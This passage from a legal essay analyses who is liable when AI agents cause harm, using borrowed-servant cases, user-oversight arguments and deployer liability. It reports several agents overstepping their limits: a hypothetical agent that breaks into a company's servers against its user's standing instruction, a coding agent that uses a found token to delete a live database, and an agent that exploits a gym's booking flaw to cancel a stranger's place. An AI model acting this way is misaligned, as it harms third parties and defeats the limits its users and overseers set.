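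By the same reasoning, an AI company's terms of use should not bind outsiders. Under Company Y's terms, users such as Alice remain responsible for what the agent does. That clause might help Y recover money from Alice, but Z never agreed to it and could still sue Y.

### Later American tests

James Tarron fell about eighteen feet at a copper smelter run by the mining company Phelps Dodge. Two temporary workers on loan from a contractor, Bowen, had removed some ramps and strung yellow caution tape around the gap instead of putting up a barrier. Tarron leaned on the tape, thinking there was a handrail. He could get only workers' compensation from Phelps Dodge, so he sued Bowen. A jury set his damages at $1.5 million and assigned 60% of the fault to Bowen, 38% to Phelps Dodge and 2% to Tarron.

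In *Tarron v. Bowen Machine & Fabricating* (2010), Bowen had lent staff to Phelps Dodge under a contract that gave Phelps Dodge no control over how they did their work. The trial judge held Bowen liable on that basis alone. The Arizona Supreme Court called contractual language "not talismanic" and ordered a new trial on whether Bowen had given up control, since there was ample evidence that Phelps Dodge had directed the work in practice. The contract was not enough to make Bowen liable, just as a contract had not excused the lender in the Liverpool case.

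The court quoted Judge Benjamin Cardozo's 1921 complaint that this area of law had "distinctions so delicate that chaos is the consequence". It found the most practical guidance in section 7.03 of the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Courts presume that the lender remains liable, but the lender can show that the borrower took over control of the worker. They consider facts such as who supplied the equipment and how long the loan lasted, and also ask which employer was better placed to prevent the injury. A lender may lose its right of control by failing to use it.

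The Arizona judges also refused to ask whose business the worker was furthering. A firm that lends out workers always furthers its own business by lending them, so the question doesn't help a court choose between the two employers.

Georgia's test is harder for a lender to meet. The lender escapes liability only if the borrower had complete control of the worker on the occasion of the injury, the lender had none, and the borrower alone had the right to dismiss the worker. *Statham v. Quang et al* (2025), a Supreme Court of Georgia decision, restated this test in a case about a medical student who held an instrument in place while two surgeons performed a hysterectomy. She moved it to the wrong position, and the patient blamed this for a cut to her rectum. The agreement between the medical school and the surgeons' practice stated that students were not employees or agents of either. The court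 held that a jury could still find the student to be the surgeons' servant, because they had told her where to put the instrument and how to move it.

*Statham* also settled that in Georgia the doctrine is a defence for the lender and does not by itself make the borrower liable. A victim who sues the borrower has to prove an ordinary respondeat superior claim. Georgia gives contracts more weight than the House of Lords did. If nobody alleges that a firm actually took control of a worker, a contract that sets out who had the right to direct the worker can decide the case.

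Workers sometimes reach the borrower through a third company. In *Wilcox v. Basehore* (2017), a man who fell fifty feet through an open hatch sued a safety planner, the planner's employer and an intermediary company. The Washington Supreme Court held that a worker lent through an intermediary can still be a borrowed servant, and that a jury should decide whether the borrower had complete control. The claim against the intermediary failed because no reasonable jury could have found that the company had a right to control the planner.

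### When both employers pay

In 1998 a factory owner, Viasystems, hired a contractor to install air conditioning. The contractor passed the ducting work to a firm called Darwell. Another firm, CAT, supplied Darwell with a fitter and his mate, Darren Strang, and a self-employed fitter engaged by Darwell supervised them both. When the CAT fitter sent Strang to fetch some parts, Strang took a short cut back by crawling through the ducting. The ducting moved and broke part of the sprinkler system, which flooded the factory.

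The trial judge assumed that only one firm could be vicariously liable, and chose CAT. In *Viasystems (Tyneside) Ltd v Thermal Transfer (Northern) Ltd and others* (2005), the Court of Appeal traced this assumption back to the 1820s and found no binding authority for it. Lord Justice May asked who had been entitled to stop Strang from crawling through the duct. Both the CAT fitter and Darwell's supervisor had that right, so both firms were liable. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the court made each contribute 50%. The trade magazine Building explains that, because liability was joint and several, Viasystems could still seek its whole loss from either firm.

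Lord Justice Rix reached the same result by different reasoning. He doubted that control should be the only test, and asked whether the worker was so closely integrated into the "work, business or organisation" of each firm that both should fairly answer for him.

English courts could still hold just one employer liable. A few months later, in *Hawley v Luminar Leisure Ltd & Ors* (2006), the Court of Appeal held a nightclub alone vicariously liable for a doorman who had punched a man and caused him permanent brain damage. A security firm employed the doorman and had agreed in its contract with the club to accept liability for its staff's defaults. The court held the club liable because of its control over the firm's staff.

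In *The Catholic Child Welfare Society and others v Various Claimants* (2012), the UK Supreme Court preferred Rix's approach for cases where two bodies might both be liable. A Catholic teaching order had sent brothers to teach at a residential school. Other organisations managed the school and employed the brothers, and former pupils brought claims for sexual abuse. The court looked at the brothers' relationship with each body separately and held that the order shared the liability. It also described the *Mersey Docks* test as so strict that a transfer was "almost impossible in practice". It added that an employer today usually directs what its employees do rather than how they do it, since many have skills that nobody else in the company could direct.

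Some lawyers disliked *Viasystems*. In an online discussion among tort scholars, Robert Stevens, then at Oxford, objected that if control over someone is enough for liability, parents should be liable for everything their children do. The article in *Building* raised the practical problem that a worker given contradictory orders by two employers will not know what to do, so a building site needs a single chain of control.

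### Lending out an AI agent

None of these cases involved software. Kolt reports an apparent consensus that AI agents are not agents in the common-law sense, so the comparisons below are inferences from the cases, and no court has to accept them.

Suppose a bank offers its customers an agent that runs on another company's model. A customer asks the agent to dispute a payment to a plumber. The agent reports the plumber to a fraud database without any evidence, and the plumber loses work. The developer resembles the lender, the bank the borrower, and the customer the man with the whistle.

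The comparison fits the customer best. She pointed out a task, as the electric light company did for its driver, and had no say in how the agent used the database. Her position would be different if she had told the agent to report the plumber as a fraudster, because she would have ordered the harmful act herself.

Alice's case is harder because her standing instruction to ask first was about how the agent should work. Under Lord Uthwatt's test, that kind of authority counts even when nobody uses it. But the winchman in *Anderson* also went ahead without waiting for a signal, and his own employer was liable.

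The bank has more control than the stevedores in Liverpool had, since it configures the agent and could have required a person to approve every report to the fraud database. But it cannot retrain the model. *Mersey Docks* focuses on the particular act that caused the harm, so who is responsible may depend on what went wrong. If the bank had told the agent to report every disputed payment, the fault would lie in how the bank, as the borrower, used the agent. If the model made up evidence against the plumber, the developer would bear more of the responsibility, though the bank could still have caught the mistake by requiring approval.

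US federal courts often use nine questions from *Ruiz v. Shell Oil* (1969), usually to decide whether an injured worker can sue the firm that borrowed him. The same questions also help to compare two ways a developer can supply a model. It can host the model on its own servers, or it can publish the model's weights (the numbers that training produces) so that the deployer runs its own copy.

| Question from *Ruiz* | Model hosted by the developer | Open-weight model run by the deployer |
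|---|---|---|
| Who controls the worker, beyond suggesting details or cooperating? | Developer through training; deployer through instructions, tools and permissions | Deployer, though the original training still has effects |
| Whose work is the worker doing? | The deployer's, although running the model is also the developer's business | The deployer's |
| Did the two firms have an agreement? | Yes, the terms of service | Yes, a licence |
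| Did the worker accept the new arrangement? | Does not apply to software | Does not apply to software |
| Did the original employer end its relationship with the worker? | No | In effect yes, for that copy |
| Who supplied the tools and the workplace? | Developer supplies the servers; deployer supplies data and most tools | Deployer |
| Did the new job last a considerable time? | A run may last minutes, a contract years | The same |
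| Who could dismiss the worker? | Either firm | Deployer |
| Who had to pay the worker? | Nobody, but the deployer pays the developer | Nobody |

A hosted model is more like Standard Oil's winch than like a sailor whom a stevedore has taken over. Standard Oil kept the winch on its own dock and charged for the hoisting, much as the developer keeps the model on its own servers and typically charges for the amount of text processed. The developer can also withdraw the model remotely. Under Georgia's test, that power alone would usually defeat the developer's defence, because it means the bank does not have the exclusive right to dismiss the agent.

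The older cases have no close equivalent to retraining. A crane owner could not change a driver's habits overnight while the driver was working at someone else's dock, but a developer that updates a hosted model may change the behavior of many deployers' agents. Some deployers may not notice until something goes wrong.

A crane driver also works for one borrower at a time, while a model can serve thousands. Courts could treat each run as a separate loan, since they already focus on the occasion of the injury. But it becomes harder to answer the Restatement's question of who was better placed to prevent the injury. The developer cannot know the details of thousands of businesses, but it may be the only party able to discover that the same error has occurred at forty banks, and it can correct the model for all of them. Each bank knows its own customers and can set its own permissions, but cannot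 see what happened at the other thirty-nine.

Publishing a model's weights is closer to selling a crane than to lending one. The developer cannot monitor, withdraw or retrain the copies that others download. Someone who sells a crane may be liable for a defect but does not employ the buyer's operator. The borrowed-servant cases therefore give little reason to hold the developer of an open-weight model vicariously liable, and a victim would have to rely on negligence or product liability.

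If a separate system provider stands between the developer and the bank, *Wilcox* suggests that the provider's position depends on what it can control. A reseller that only passes on access might drop out of the case, like the intermediary in Washington, but a provider that built the tools and the approval steps probably would not.

### Shadow principals

Users of AI agents often cannot see who is directing the agents, whereas the people on Standard Oil's dock could see who blew the whistle and could find out who paid the winchman. Christina Lee (2025) argues in *AI Agents' Shadow Principals* that agency law lacks adequate tools to deal with the companies that design, build and market agents. An agent appears to act for its user, but these companies, which Lee calls shadow principals, have a "persistent, extensive, obscured, though incomplete influence" over what it does. She also calls them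 "developers", though the description covers many system providers too.

Stocker and Lehr (2025) apply the idea more widely in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, counting platform providers and advertisers among the shadow principals. For example, a shopping agent might favour a shop that pays the agent's maker, and the user would see only a recommendation. Stanford HAI's *Designing Loyalty* (2026) warns that no rules require companies to disclose such conflicts of interest. It proposes a duty of loyalty for developers and deployers of consumer agents, particularly in fields such as finance and healthcare.

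Hidden influence weakens the case for treating the user as the agent's master. Alice may think she controls how her agent works, while instructions she has never seen override hers. Hidden influence also makes the borrowed-servant tests harder to apply, because to prove who had control, a victim needs information that the companies hold.

Still, a developer can influence an agent without controlling a particular act. Training the model to be polite influenced every conversation the bank's agent holds, but it had nothing to do with the report about the plumber. Following *Mersey Docks*, we could limit Lee's idea by asking whether the hidden principal had authority over the act that did the harm. Lee herself wants to adapt the tools of agency law rather than abandon them.

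### One master or two

A rule that allows two masters fits hosted agents better. Under a one-master rule, the presumption against the lender would often leave the developer with the whole loss, even where the bank gave the agent access to the fraud database and required no approval. If the court instead found that control had passed to the bank, the bank would bear a loss caused partly by a model it could not retrain. Strang's two supervisors were in a similar position, since either could have told him not to crawl through the duct.

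Rix's test could make the developer answerable for almost everything that thousands of deployers do with its model, because running the model is part of the developer's business, just as the bank's agent is part of the bank's. That would include harm that follows directly from a deployer's own instructions. May's test is narrower because it depends on who was entitled to prevent the particular act. It therefore suits agents better, even though the UK Supreme Court preferred Rix's.

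The problem of contradictory orders that Building raises is less serious for software than for a labourer, because developers can train models to rank the instructions they receive. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published rules for how its models should behave, puts the company's own rules above the instructions of firms that build products on its models, and those firms' instructions above the user's. This gives the agent a chain of control, although the models do not always follow it. Because the developer is at the top of that chain, it is difficult for it to argue that it handed control to the deployer.

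Desai and Riedl warn that the more people treat software as an independent agent, the more companies will try to limit their liability for what it does. The borrowed-servant defence would give them one way to do so. A developer could argue that its model is a worker that now belongs to the bank, while the bank could cite the terms of service to argue that it is still the developer's. A two-master rule makes the defence less useful because a firm can no longer escape liability just by showing that the other firm had control.

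In the midnight booking, a court applying May's test might find that Y could have blocked the break-in with tighter permissions and that the developer could have trained the model not to attempt it. Z could then claim its whole loss from either company and leave them to divide it. Alice would owe nothing under this rule unless the court decided that her instruction to ask first gave her authority over how the agent worked.

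## The view that users should oversee the agents they instruct

The employment cases mostly weigh against holding Alice responsible, but there are good reasons to do so. Nobody would have broken into Z's servers if she had not wanted a place in a class. She chose the task and the time, gave the agent a link to her card details, and would have benefited from the result.

A user also knows what the task is for, which the companies behind the agent usually don't. When Heyneman's agent promised 24,000 Swiss francs to get him to Davos, an engineer at an AI company could not have known whether he would be pleased, as a rich executive might have been. Even if the agent has to ask for approval, someone must decide whether to give it, and the user knows whether the action serves their purpose.

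Users also control much of what an agent can access. In April 2026 a coding agent at PocketOS, a small firm that makes software for car rental businesses, ran into a problem with a login credential. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the agent found an access token for the firm's cloud provider in an unrelated file and used it to delete the storage volume that held the live database. The company that trained the model could not have known the token was there, but someone at PocketOS could have kept it out of the agent's reach.

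Some users would rather not know how their agent gets its results. If users were never held responsible for the harm their agents did, someone could ask for a place in a full class, deliberately avoid asking how the agent got it, and face no consequences when another person lost their place. An agent usually reports to its user first, so the user is often the first person able to object.

Herbosch (2025) also argues, in *How Existing Liability Frameworks Can Handle Agentic AI Harms*, that an imperfect tool can be very useful to people who know its faults. If the developer had to pay whenever somebody used such a tool unwisely, it might not release the tool, and careful users would have to go without it.

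### Ferguson's tool

Andrew Ferguson chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer-protection law against businesses. At a Reuters event on 25 September 2026, he objected to treating AI agents as independent actors. "If someone tells a tool to do something, and the tool does it," he said, nobody would ask what to do about the tool. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) calls this the administration's clearest message so far on liability for agents. According to *Why AI Agent Liability Follows The Instruction* (Hennis, 2026), Ferguson also said that some companies had described systems acting beyond human control, but that the logs later showed the systems carrying out instructions.

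Ferguson was talking about AI companies. Within days, news reports confirmed that the FTC was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. OpenAI had both built and instructed the agents in the Hugging Face tests, so Ferguson did not have to choose between the builder and the instructor. Applying his principle to an ordinary customer is an inference. Hennis, who writes for a training company, partly supports it, arguing that responsibility falls on whoever gave the instruction, and that in a firm using agents this will often be the firm's own staff.

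Ferguson's earlier record gives the inference some support. In 2024 he dissented when the FTC took action against Rytr, whose AI writing tool could produce fake consumer reviews. He argued that the agency was overreaching by penalising a developer because others might use a multipurpose tool to deceive. The FTC withdrew the order in 2025, under his leadership. If the developer of such a tool is not at fault for a fake review, the obvious person left to blame is the customer who asked for it.

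The principle is convincing when the agent does what the user instructed. A user who orders fake reviews can't complain about being held responsible for them. But Alice asked for a place in a class and told the agent to check with her before doing anything drastic. Her instructions and the agent's log would show that the agent did something she had not asked for, and Ferguson's remark about tools doesn't cover that case.

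### What the terms of use add

Companies can also put responsibility on users by contract. Read literally, Company Y's clause about "unexpected actions" makes Alice responsible for the break-in no matter how carefully she supervised the agent.

The arguments for user oversight support only a duty of reasonable care, with liability for negligence, whereas Y's clause is closer to strict liability. Alice's control over her card details is a reason to expect her to be careful with them, but it doesn't justify making her pay for a fault that she could neither see nor prevent.

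The clause is also a poor warning. A useful one would describe a particular behaviour and a precaution against it. For example, Y could warn users that the agent may look for another way to reach a website or file that is unavailable, and advise them not to leave it running overnight with access to their accounts. Alice could act on that, whereas her only responses to a general warning of "unexpected actions" are to watch everything the agent does or stop using the product.

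### Professionals and consumers

What counts as reasonable care depends on who the user is. Herbosch argues that users' accountability "should scale with their capacity to make informed deployment decisions". A doctor who knows an AI tool's error rate and still relies solely on its analysis to treat a patient should not be able to pass all the blame to the developer. Herbosch takes a similar view of someone who replaces their lawyer with ChatGPT despite explicit warnings. But when a system is too complex for its users to understand the risks, as with a self-driving car, he thinks it makes no sense to move responsibility away from the developer.

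The person who sacks their lawyer after reading a warning about that risk mainly hurts their own case. Z and the people whose data leaked saw no warning and didn't choose to use an agent. A warning can therefore justify leaving users with their own losses more easily than it can settle who should compensate strangers.

Pearson (2026), in *Whodunit?*, would protect most users from claims by those strangers. He proposes a "negligence shield", under which a user who was merely careless would not be liable for a tort or crime that an AI committed under their supervision. The claimant or prosecutor would have to prove at least recklessness, which Pearson defines as having thought of the possible harm and ignored it. Liability would pass to the AI's developer or, if a different company brought the AI to market, to that company.

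A claimant could remove the shield in any of three situations:

- The user has technical expertise in AI.
- The same model has already done something similar, and wrongful, under the user's supervision. Pearson adapts this from the rule that a dog's owner becomes strictly liable once they know the dog is dangerous.
- The user deliberately chose a model that was clearly designed to be dangerous, such as a generator of pornographic deepfakes.

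Pearson's main reason is that supervision requires knowledge and power, and most users have little of either. They would have to anticipate each way the AI might go wrong and be able to block it. If users were liable for every careless use, cautious people would avoid anything that might conceivably end badly, including many harmless uses. Developers know more about which requests cause trouble and can restrict only those.

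He writes mainly about chatbots and image generators. His argument is weaker for agents in one way, because someone who gives an agent a bank card can take it back, and so has more power over the outcome than someone who reads a chatbot's answer. It is stronger in another, because an agent may act before its user has anything to check, while a chatbot's user can check a draft before sending it.

Herbosch and Pearson also consider different kinds of expertise. Herbosch's doctor knows medicine and can recognise a bad diagnosis. Pearson's first exception is for people who know about AI, and many doctors and lawyers don't. Pearson cites *United States v. Cohen* (2024), in which a court declined to punish a lawyer over invented cases from Google's chatbot Bard. The court thought the lawyer had been negligent, "perhaps even grossly negligent", but accepted that he had believed in good faith that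 a reputable source had supplied them.

Pearson treats this leniency as a model for his shield, but it seems too generous as a general rule for professionals. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists without knowing anything about neural networks. It would be better to hold professionals to the checks their work already requires, whether or not they understand AI. Pearson's test fits better when an agent operates other people's websites, because knowing how agents tend to misbehave is probably more useful there than any profession's training.

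Pearson suggests that companies could require new users to take a tutorial that would teach them enough about the dangers to remove the shield. A consumer could then lose, within minutes of signing up, the protection that he justified by the difficulty of understanding AI. The company would have an incentive to make the tutorial good enough to shift liability to users, but not necessarily good enough to help them supervise an agent.

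Other proposals treat the consumer as someone to protect from the agent. A draft American bill, the AI AGENT Act, would require an agent with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards to behave in a "fiduciary-like manner", according to a summary by Senator Warner's office (2026). A fiduciary, such as a trustee, must put the client's interests first. People generally use fiduciaries because they can't supervise the work closely themselves.

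### The pilates class in Melbourne

A real case from 2026 resembles Alice's. *AI agent hacks gym to get its user a spot in pilates class* (Tidy, 2026) describes the case of Andrew Bird, who runs a company that makes AI software for documents. Bird wanted places in pilates classes that were often full. He used OpenClaw, a program that lets people give an AI agent tasks by WhatsApp, with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 as the model. He had already used it to manage his emails and calendar and to book restaurants.

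By Bird's account, the agent found a way to book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed, and told him so. Bird, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, then asked whether it could move him to the top. The agent replied that the booking system had "zero authorisations checks on cancelling other people's reservations". It had tested this by cancelling the first person's place, which moved Bird up to third. He asked the agent to restore that person's place, but it could not. He then had it write a report on the security flaw and alert those responsible for the system.

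Bird told this story to ABC News in Australia, which published it in August, about four months after the events. Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout* reproduced part of the exchange with the agent from the ABC's coverage. The Australian Signals Directorate, the government's cyber security agency, relayed the ABC's report in a public notice (ASD, 2026) but added no findings of its own.

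The rest of the account depends on Bird's word and on what the agent reported to him. He has deleted his blog post about the incident without explaining why, and he declined an interview with the BBC, for which Tidy writes. Information Age reported considerable public scepticism about the story because Bird's company sells AI products and he might gain from a story about a powerful agent. Neither outlet reported confirmation from the gym or its software supplier.

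Reports also differ on details. The ABC passage quoted in Schneier on Security's *AI Genie in the Wild* (2026) says the agent booked several weeks ahead, while Tidy writes of months. The more important difference is in the wording of Bird's second request. In the ABC's version he asked whether a move up the list was possible, whereas Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports that he asked the agent to move him. Ferguson's principle depends on what the user told the tool to do, and asking whether something is possible is not necessarily an instruction to do it.

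If Bird's account is accurate, the case for holding him responsible is much stronger for the waiting list than for the early bookings. When he first asked for classes, he had no obvious reason to expect the agent to do more than it had done when booking restaurants. By the time he asked about the waiting list, he knew that the agent had just got round one of the gym's rules. Unless someone dropped out, he could move up only by displacing someone else. A careful user would have told the agent to stay within the rules, or to describe its plan before acting.

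Pearson's shield would probably not protect Bird. He works in AI, which is enough to remove it, and the early bookings might also count as a similar previous incident. The stranger who lost a place would still have to prove that Bird had been careless. On Herbosch's view, Bird would also be more accountable than most people who use an agent privately, because he was well placed to understand what he had set up. An ordinary gym member who typed the same words into a ready-made app would have a better defence.

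A criminal charge would be harder to support. Bird says he never meant to cancel anyone's place. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the law professor Paul Ohm testified that American hacking statutes fit agents badly, because the main federal one requires a person to "intentionally access" a computer. A user who wanted only a pilates class may not have had that intention.

### What users cannot see, change or pay for

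ASD tells individuals to use agents only for low-risk tasks that involve nothing sensitive. Booking a gym class sounds like such a task, but the risk came from a flaw in the gym's booking system, which Bird had no reason to know about.

ASD also wants a person to review and approve an agent's actions, particularly when they may affect other users. That would have helped if the agent had stopped to ask. Instead, it tested the flaw by using it on a real person, and the first message Bird received about the cancellation came after the harm. Even if he had been watching closely, he could have intervened only if the software had shown him the step in advance, and the system provider usually decides whether it does.

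Users also cannot repair the model. Bird could give his own agent stricter instructions, and his report could help the supplier fix the booking system, but neither would change how the model behaves for anyone else. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading companies will usually refuse to do this sort of thing. If he is right, developers can use training to prevent much of what users would otherwise have to catch one run at a time. A user can switch to a better model, but must first find out that it is better.

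Companies sometimes argue that users can check an AI's output for themselves. A German court rejected that defence in June 2026, in a case about the AI summaries that Google shows with its search results. The case did not concern an agent, and the ruling does not decide who must supervise one. But the defence looks weaker for an agent that acts first and reports afterwards, because someone reading a summary can at least look for another source before relying on it.

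Finally, most individuals cannot pay for serious damage. Alice's agent did far more damage than Bird's, which made a stranger lose a place on a waiting list. If the law made Alice alone responsible, many victims might recover very little, even after winning in court.

### Alice's share

Alice did most of what a user should do under this view. She set a payment limit and gave the agent a standing instruction to ask first, which it knowingly disregarded. She was asleep, but people buy agents for errands like a booking that opens at midnight, and Y sold hers for everyday use.

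Her only warning was about "unexpected actions", so it seems too much to expect that she, as a consumer, would have stayed up or told the agent to give up if anything went wrong. Under a duty of reasonable care, she would probably owe Z nothing. Pearson's shield would lead to the same result, since nothing suggests that she is an AI expert or that the agent had done anything similar before. Only a rule as strict as Y's terms would make her pay the whole bill, which she probably couldn't afford.

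## The view that the deploying firm should oversee agents as an employer does

If Alice probably owes Z nothing and couldn't pay much anyway, Z's lawyers will look for a business to sue. When an agent works for a firm, that firm is the obvious candidate. A bank that replaces a clerk with an AI agent still decides what work gets done and keeps the profit, so it seems natural to hold the bank responsible for the agent as it was for the clerk.

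### The argument, premise by premise

The argument extends respondeat superior to AI agents. It can be set out using the bank whose agent reported a plumber to a fraud database without evidence:

1. The bank decides how the agent works. It put the agent on payment disputes, gave it access to the fraud database and chose whether an employee had to approve each report.
2. The bank profits, because it no longer pays a clerk to do the job.
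3. The bank can insure against rare mistakes and spread the cost among its customers.
4. The plumber can identify the bank, whose name is on the report. He may never learn which company trained the model.
5. If a clerk had wrongfully filed the same report, the bank would be liable however well it had supervised the clerk. The plumber loses just as much work when an agent files it.

The bank should therefore be liable for the agent's wrongs without proof of fault. It would then have a reason to limit, watch and correct the agent, because it would pay for any wrong it failed to prevent.

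The first four premises are the usual reasons for respondeat superior, applied to AI agents. The fifth is that a firm shouldn't be able to escape liability by replacing its staff with software. Otherwise the bank might prefer the agent even if the clerk made fewer mistakes.

English law may already let a firm avoid vicarious liability by replacing an employee with an AI agent. In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of lawyers and academics, published a non-binding statement on AI harms. According to an article in Solicitors Journal, the taskforce found vicarious liability difficult to apply directly to AI systems. But an employer may still be vicariously liable when a human employee causes harm by using AI at work. A bank might therefore be liable if a clerk used an AI agent to prepare a report, but escape vicarious liability if it removed the clerk and let the agent file the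 report alone.

The first premise is open to a different objection. Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, imagine a user who asks an agent for a report on market trends. The agent creates other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. In American copyright law, vicarious liability requires a "right and ability to supervise" the infringement, and the user may have had no such ability. By that reasoning, a firm would be safer from liability with an agent it could not supervise. The employment rule largely avoids this problem, because a right to control counts even if the firm never uses it. The bank could not follow every step of the agent's reasoning, but it could have required approval for every report.

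Some regulators already expect a deployer's managers to take responsibility before anything goes wrong. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority has told banks that their boards and senior management "remain accountable for all AI-driven decisions". As Solicitors Journal points out, accountability to a regulator does not determine who must compensate a victim.

### Lior's answer to "who is the principal?"

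Lior (2020) makes the employer argument most fully, in *AI Entities as AI Agents*. She calls AI systems "judgment-proof", meaning that a victim who won a case against one would collect nothing. Other scholars have compared AI to products, animals or "electronic persons". In her view, all these comparisons end with a human or company paying damages that the AI cannot pay. She accepts that AI systems are not really servants, but she prefers that comparison because it leads directly to strict liability for the principal.

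*Agents Aren't Agents* finds little danger that an AI agent will pursue interests of its own, and Lior takes the same view. She worries instead that "excessive loyalty" may lead an agent to take bizarre or extreme measures to finish its task.

Strict liability would also affect how much a firm uses its agents, because the firm would pay for each wrong they commit. Under a negligence rule, a bank that takes reasonable care pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it can ignore them when deciding whether to give its agent a thousand disputes or a million.

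Lior considers two ways to identify the principal. One is to ask who sent the agent on the particular task, which might often be the user. She finds this approach in Israeli agency law but prefers to ask who is best able to monitor, supervise and guide the agent, because that party can best decide whether to spend money on improving it or on paying for its accidents.

She would not name this party in advance, because control varies from case to case. She expects designers and manufacturers to have more control early in an agent's development, and owners and operators to have more as use spreads. Where several parties share control, she would make them jointly and severally liable.

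One of her examples is a security robot that runs over an infant while patrolling a shopping mall's car park. The mall chose the route and could monitor the robot remotely, so the mall is the principal. But if the designer already knew about the malfunction and failed to update the software, the designer is a principal too, since the mall could not have updated it. In another example, a technology company follows the recommendations of a discriminatory hiring algorithm. If the company chose the algorithm's criteria, it is the sole principal, even though it could not have predicted the result. If the designer built the criteria in, the case for sharing liability is stronger.

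Lior had in mind systems built for a particular job, such as the patrol robot. A bank's agent today runs on a general-purpose model that the developer trained for thousands of customers, so her test would probably make the developer a second principal more often than her examples suggest. Her case-by-case approach also leaves a firm unsure, before an accident, whether it should be overseeing the agent. Joint and several liability helps because any firm that might be a principal has to plan for the possibility of paying all the damages.

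### Liability for whoever runs the model

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, an online post written after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, proposes making anyone who deploys a model liable for its actions as if they had taken those actions themselves. Where the law requires intent, a court would ask whether the AI had it. The post argues that regulation works best when the party most able to prevent harm bears full responsibility regardless of fault, because that party then has to reduce the harm and cannot protect itself with paperwork showing that it was careful.

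In the post's examples, the deployer is whoever runs the model. Anthropic is responsible if it runs Claude on Google's hardware, and Google is responsible if it runs Kimi, a Chinese open-weight model, on its own hardware. Someone who runs a DeepSeek model at home is responsible for what it does. A firm therefore could not avoid liability by choosing an open-weight model.

For a hosted model, the proposal may lead to a different result than the employer argument. The bank puts the agent to work, but the developer runs the model and the bank only sends it requests. Read literally, the proposal would make the developer rather than the bank liable, even if the bank had given the agent access to the fraud database and required no approval.

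The post proposes extending the rule to criminal liability, which drew most of the readers' objections. One reader compared AI to a dog, arguing that the owner should pay for a victim's stitches but that the law should not treat the owner as having bitten someone. The post's author replied that an AI is more like an employee than a dog. Another reader answered that prosecutors rarely charge a company over a single act of misconduct by a junior employee, so the proposal would treat a company more harshly for misconduct by its AI than by its staff.

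These objections do not affect a rule limited to compensation. A more practical problem is that people could set up a company with no assets just to run a risky model, and victims would have nobody to sue who could pay them. Open-weight models make this easier because anyone can download one. One reader suggested compulsory insurance, as for cars, which would help if the authorities could find out who was running the models.

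### Air Canada's chatbot

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a deployer lost a case before the Civil Resolution Tribunal over what its software told a customer. In November 2022, Air Canada's chatbot told Jake Moffatt that he could apply for a bereavement discount within 90 days of the ticket's date, even after travelling. The same reply linked to a page that contradicted this.

Moffatt flew from Vancouver to Toronto and back and applied for the discount within a week of the first booking. In February 2023, an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the two sides could not agree on a refund.

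Air Canada argued, without explaining why, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Taken literally, the argument would have covered its human staff as well. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, summed up the airline's position in his own words as treating the chatbot as a "separate legal entity", and called it "a remarkable submission". He held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make it accurate. He also held that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded C$650.88 for the fares, plus interest and fees.

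The decision supports the fourth premise well, because Moffatt knew whom to claim against and Rivers did not need to find out who had built the chatbot. It gives much less support to employer-style liability. Rivers decided the case on negligent misrepresentation, so the airline was liable for its own lack of care towards a customer who relied on its statement. He did not say what precaution the airline should have taken, and the airline gave him no information about how the chatbot worked.

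The case was also a small claim, decided without an oral hearing, in which Moffatt represented himself and an employee represented the airline. Other courts need not follow the decision. The chatbot only gave a customer wrong information, whereas the agents in the bank and class-booking cases acted on their own and harmed outsiders.

### How Workday became an "agent"

Derek Mobley sued Workday, the system provider, rather than the employers that deployed its software to screen applicants. He is a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression. By his account, he had applied since 2017 for more than 100 jobs at companies that used the software, and all of them rejected him. He sent one application at 12:55 a.m. and received the rejection at 1:50.

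Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that federal discrimination law did not cover it. Judge Rita Lin let the main claims proceed in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024). The discrimination statutes define an employer to include "any agent of" an employer. Lin held that a company can be such an agent if employers hand it a function they traditionally perform themselves, such as rejecting applicants. The agent here is Workday, not its software. She found that Mobley had plausibly alleged that Workday's customers had done this.

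By contrast, if an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out every applicant over forty, the spreadsheet's maker would not be the employer's agent, because the spreadsheet takes no part in choosing whom to hire.

Lin also put a hypothetical to Workday's lawyer. A vendor sells a screening tool that it knows will reject everyone who attended a historically Black college, but the employers who buy it don't know this and don't intend to discriminate. If the law did not cover the vendor, it seemed that nobody would be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin saw no reason to treat screening by software differently from screening by people, since employers could otherwise avoid the law by delegating decisions to a program. Her argument is close to the fifth premise, but she used it to extend liability beyond the deployer to its supplier.

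The ruling extends liability from the employer to its agent, which is the reverse of respondeat superior, and the employer remains liable even when it delegates. The ruling also depends on the wording of the discrimination statutes, so it would not directly help the plumber or Z.

As of December 2026, no court has decided whether Workday's software discriminated against anyone. The 2024 order took Mobley's allegations as true, as judges must at that stage, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed other applicants to join the age claim, and more than 15,000 did. The standard for provisional permission is low, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), and courts look more closely at the evidence if the defendant later asks them to break up the group.

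In June 2026, Judge Lin mostly denied Workday's request to dismiss newer claims. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that one of these claims alleges the software treated gaps in a person's employment history as a sign of disability or illness. Workday says its tools look only at qualifications and do not make hiring decisions.

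On 10 November, Workday asked Lin to break up the age group and to reject nationwide classes that could include millions of applicants. She will hear both requests on 9 March 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026).

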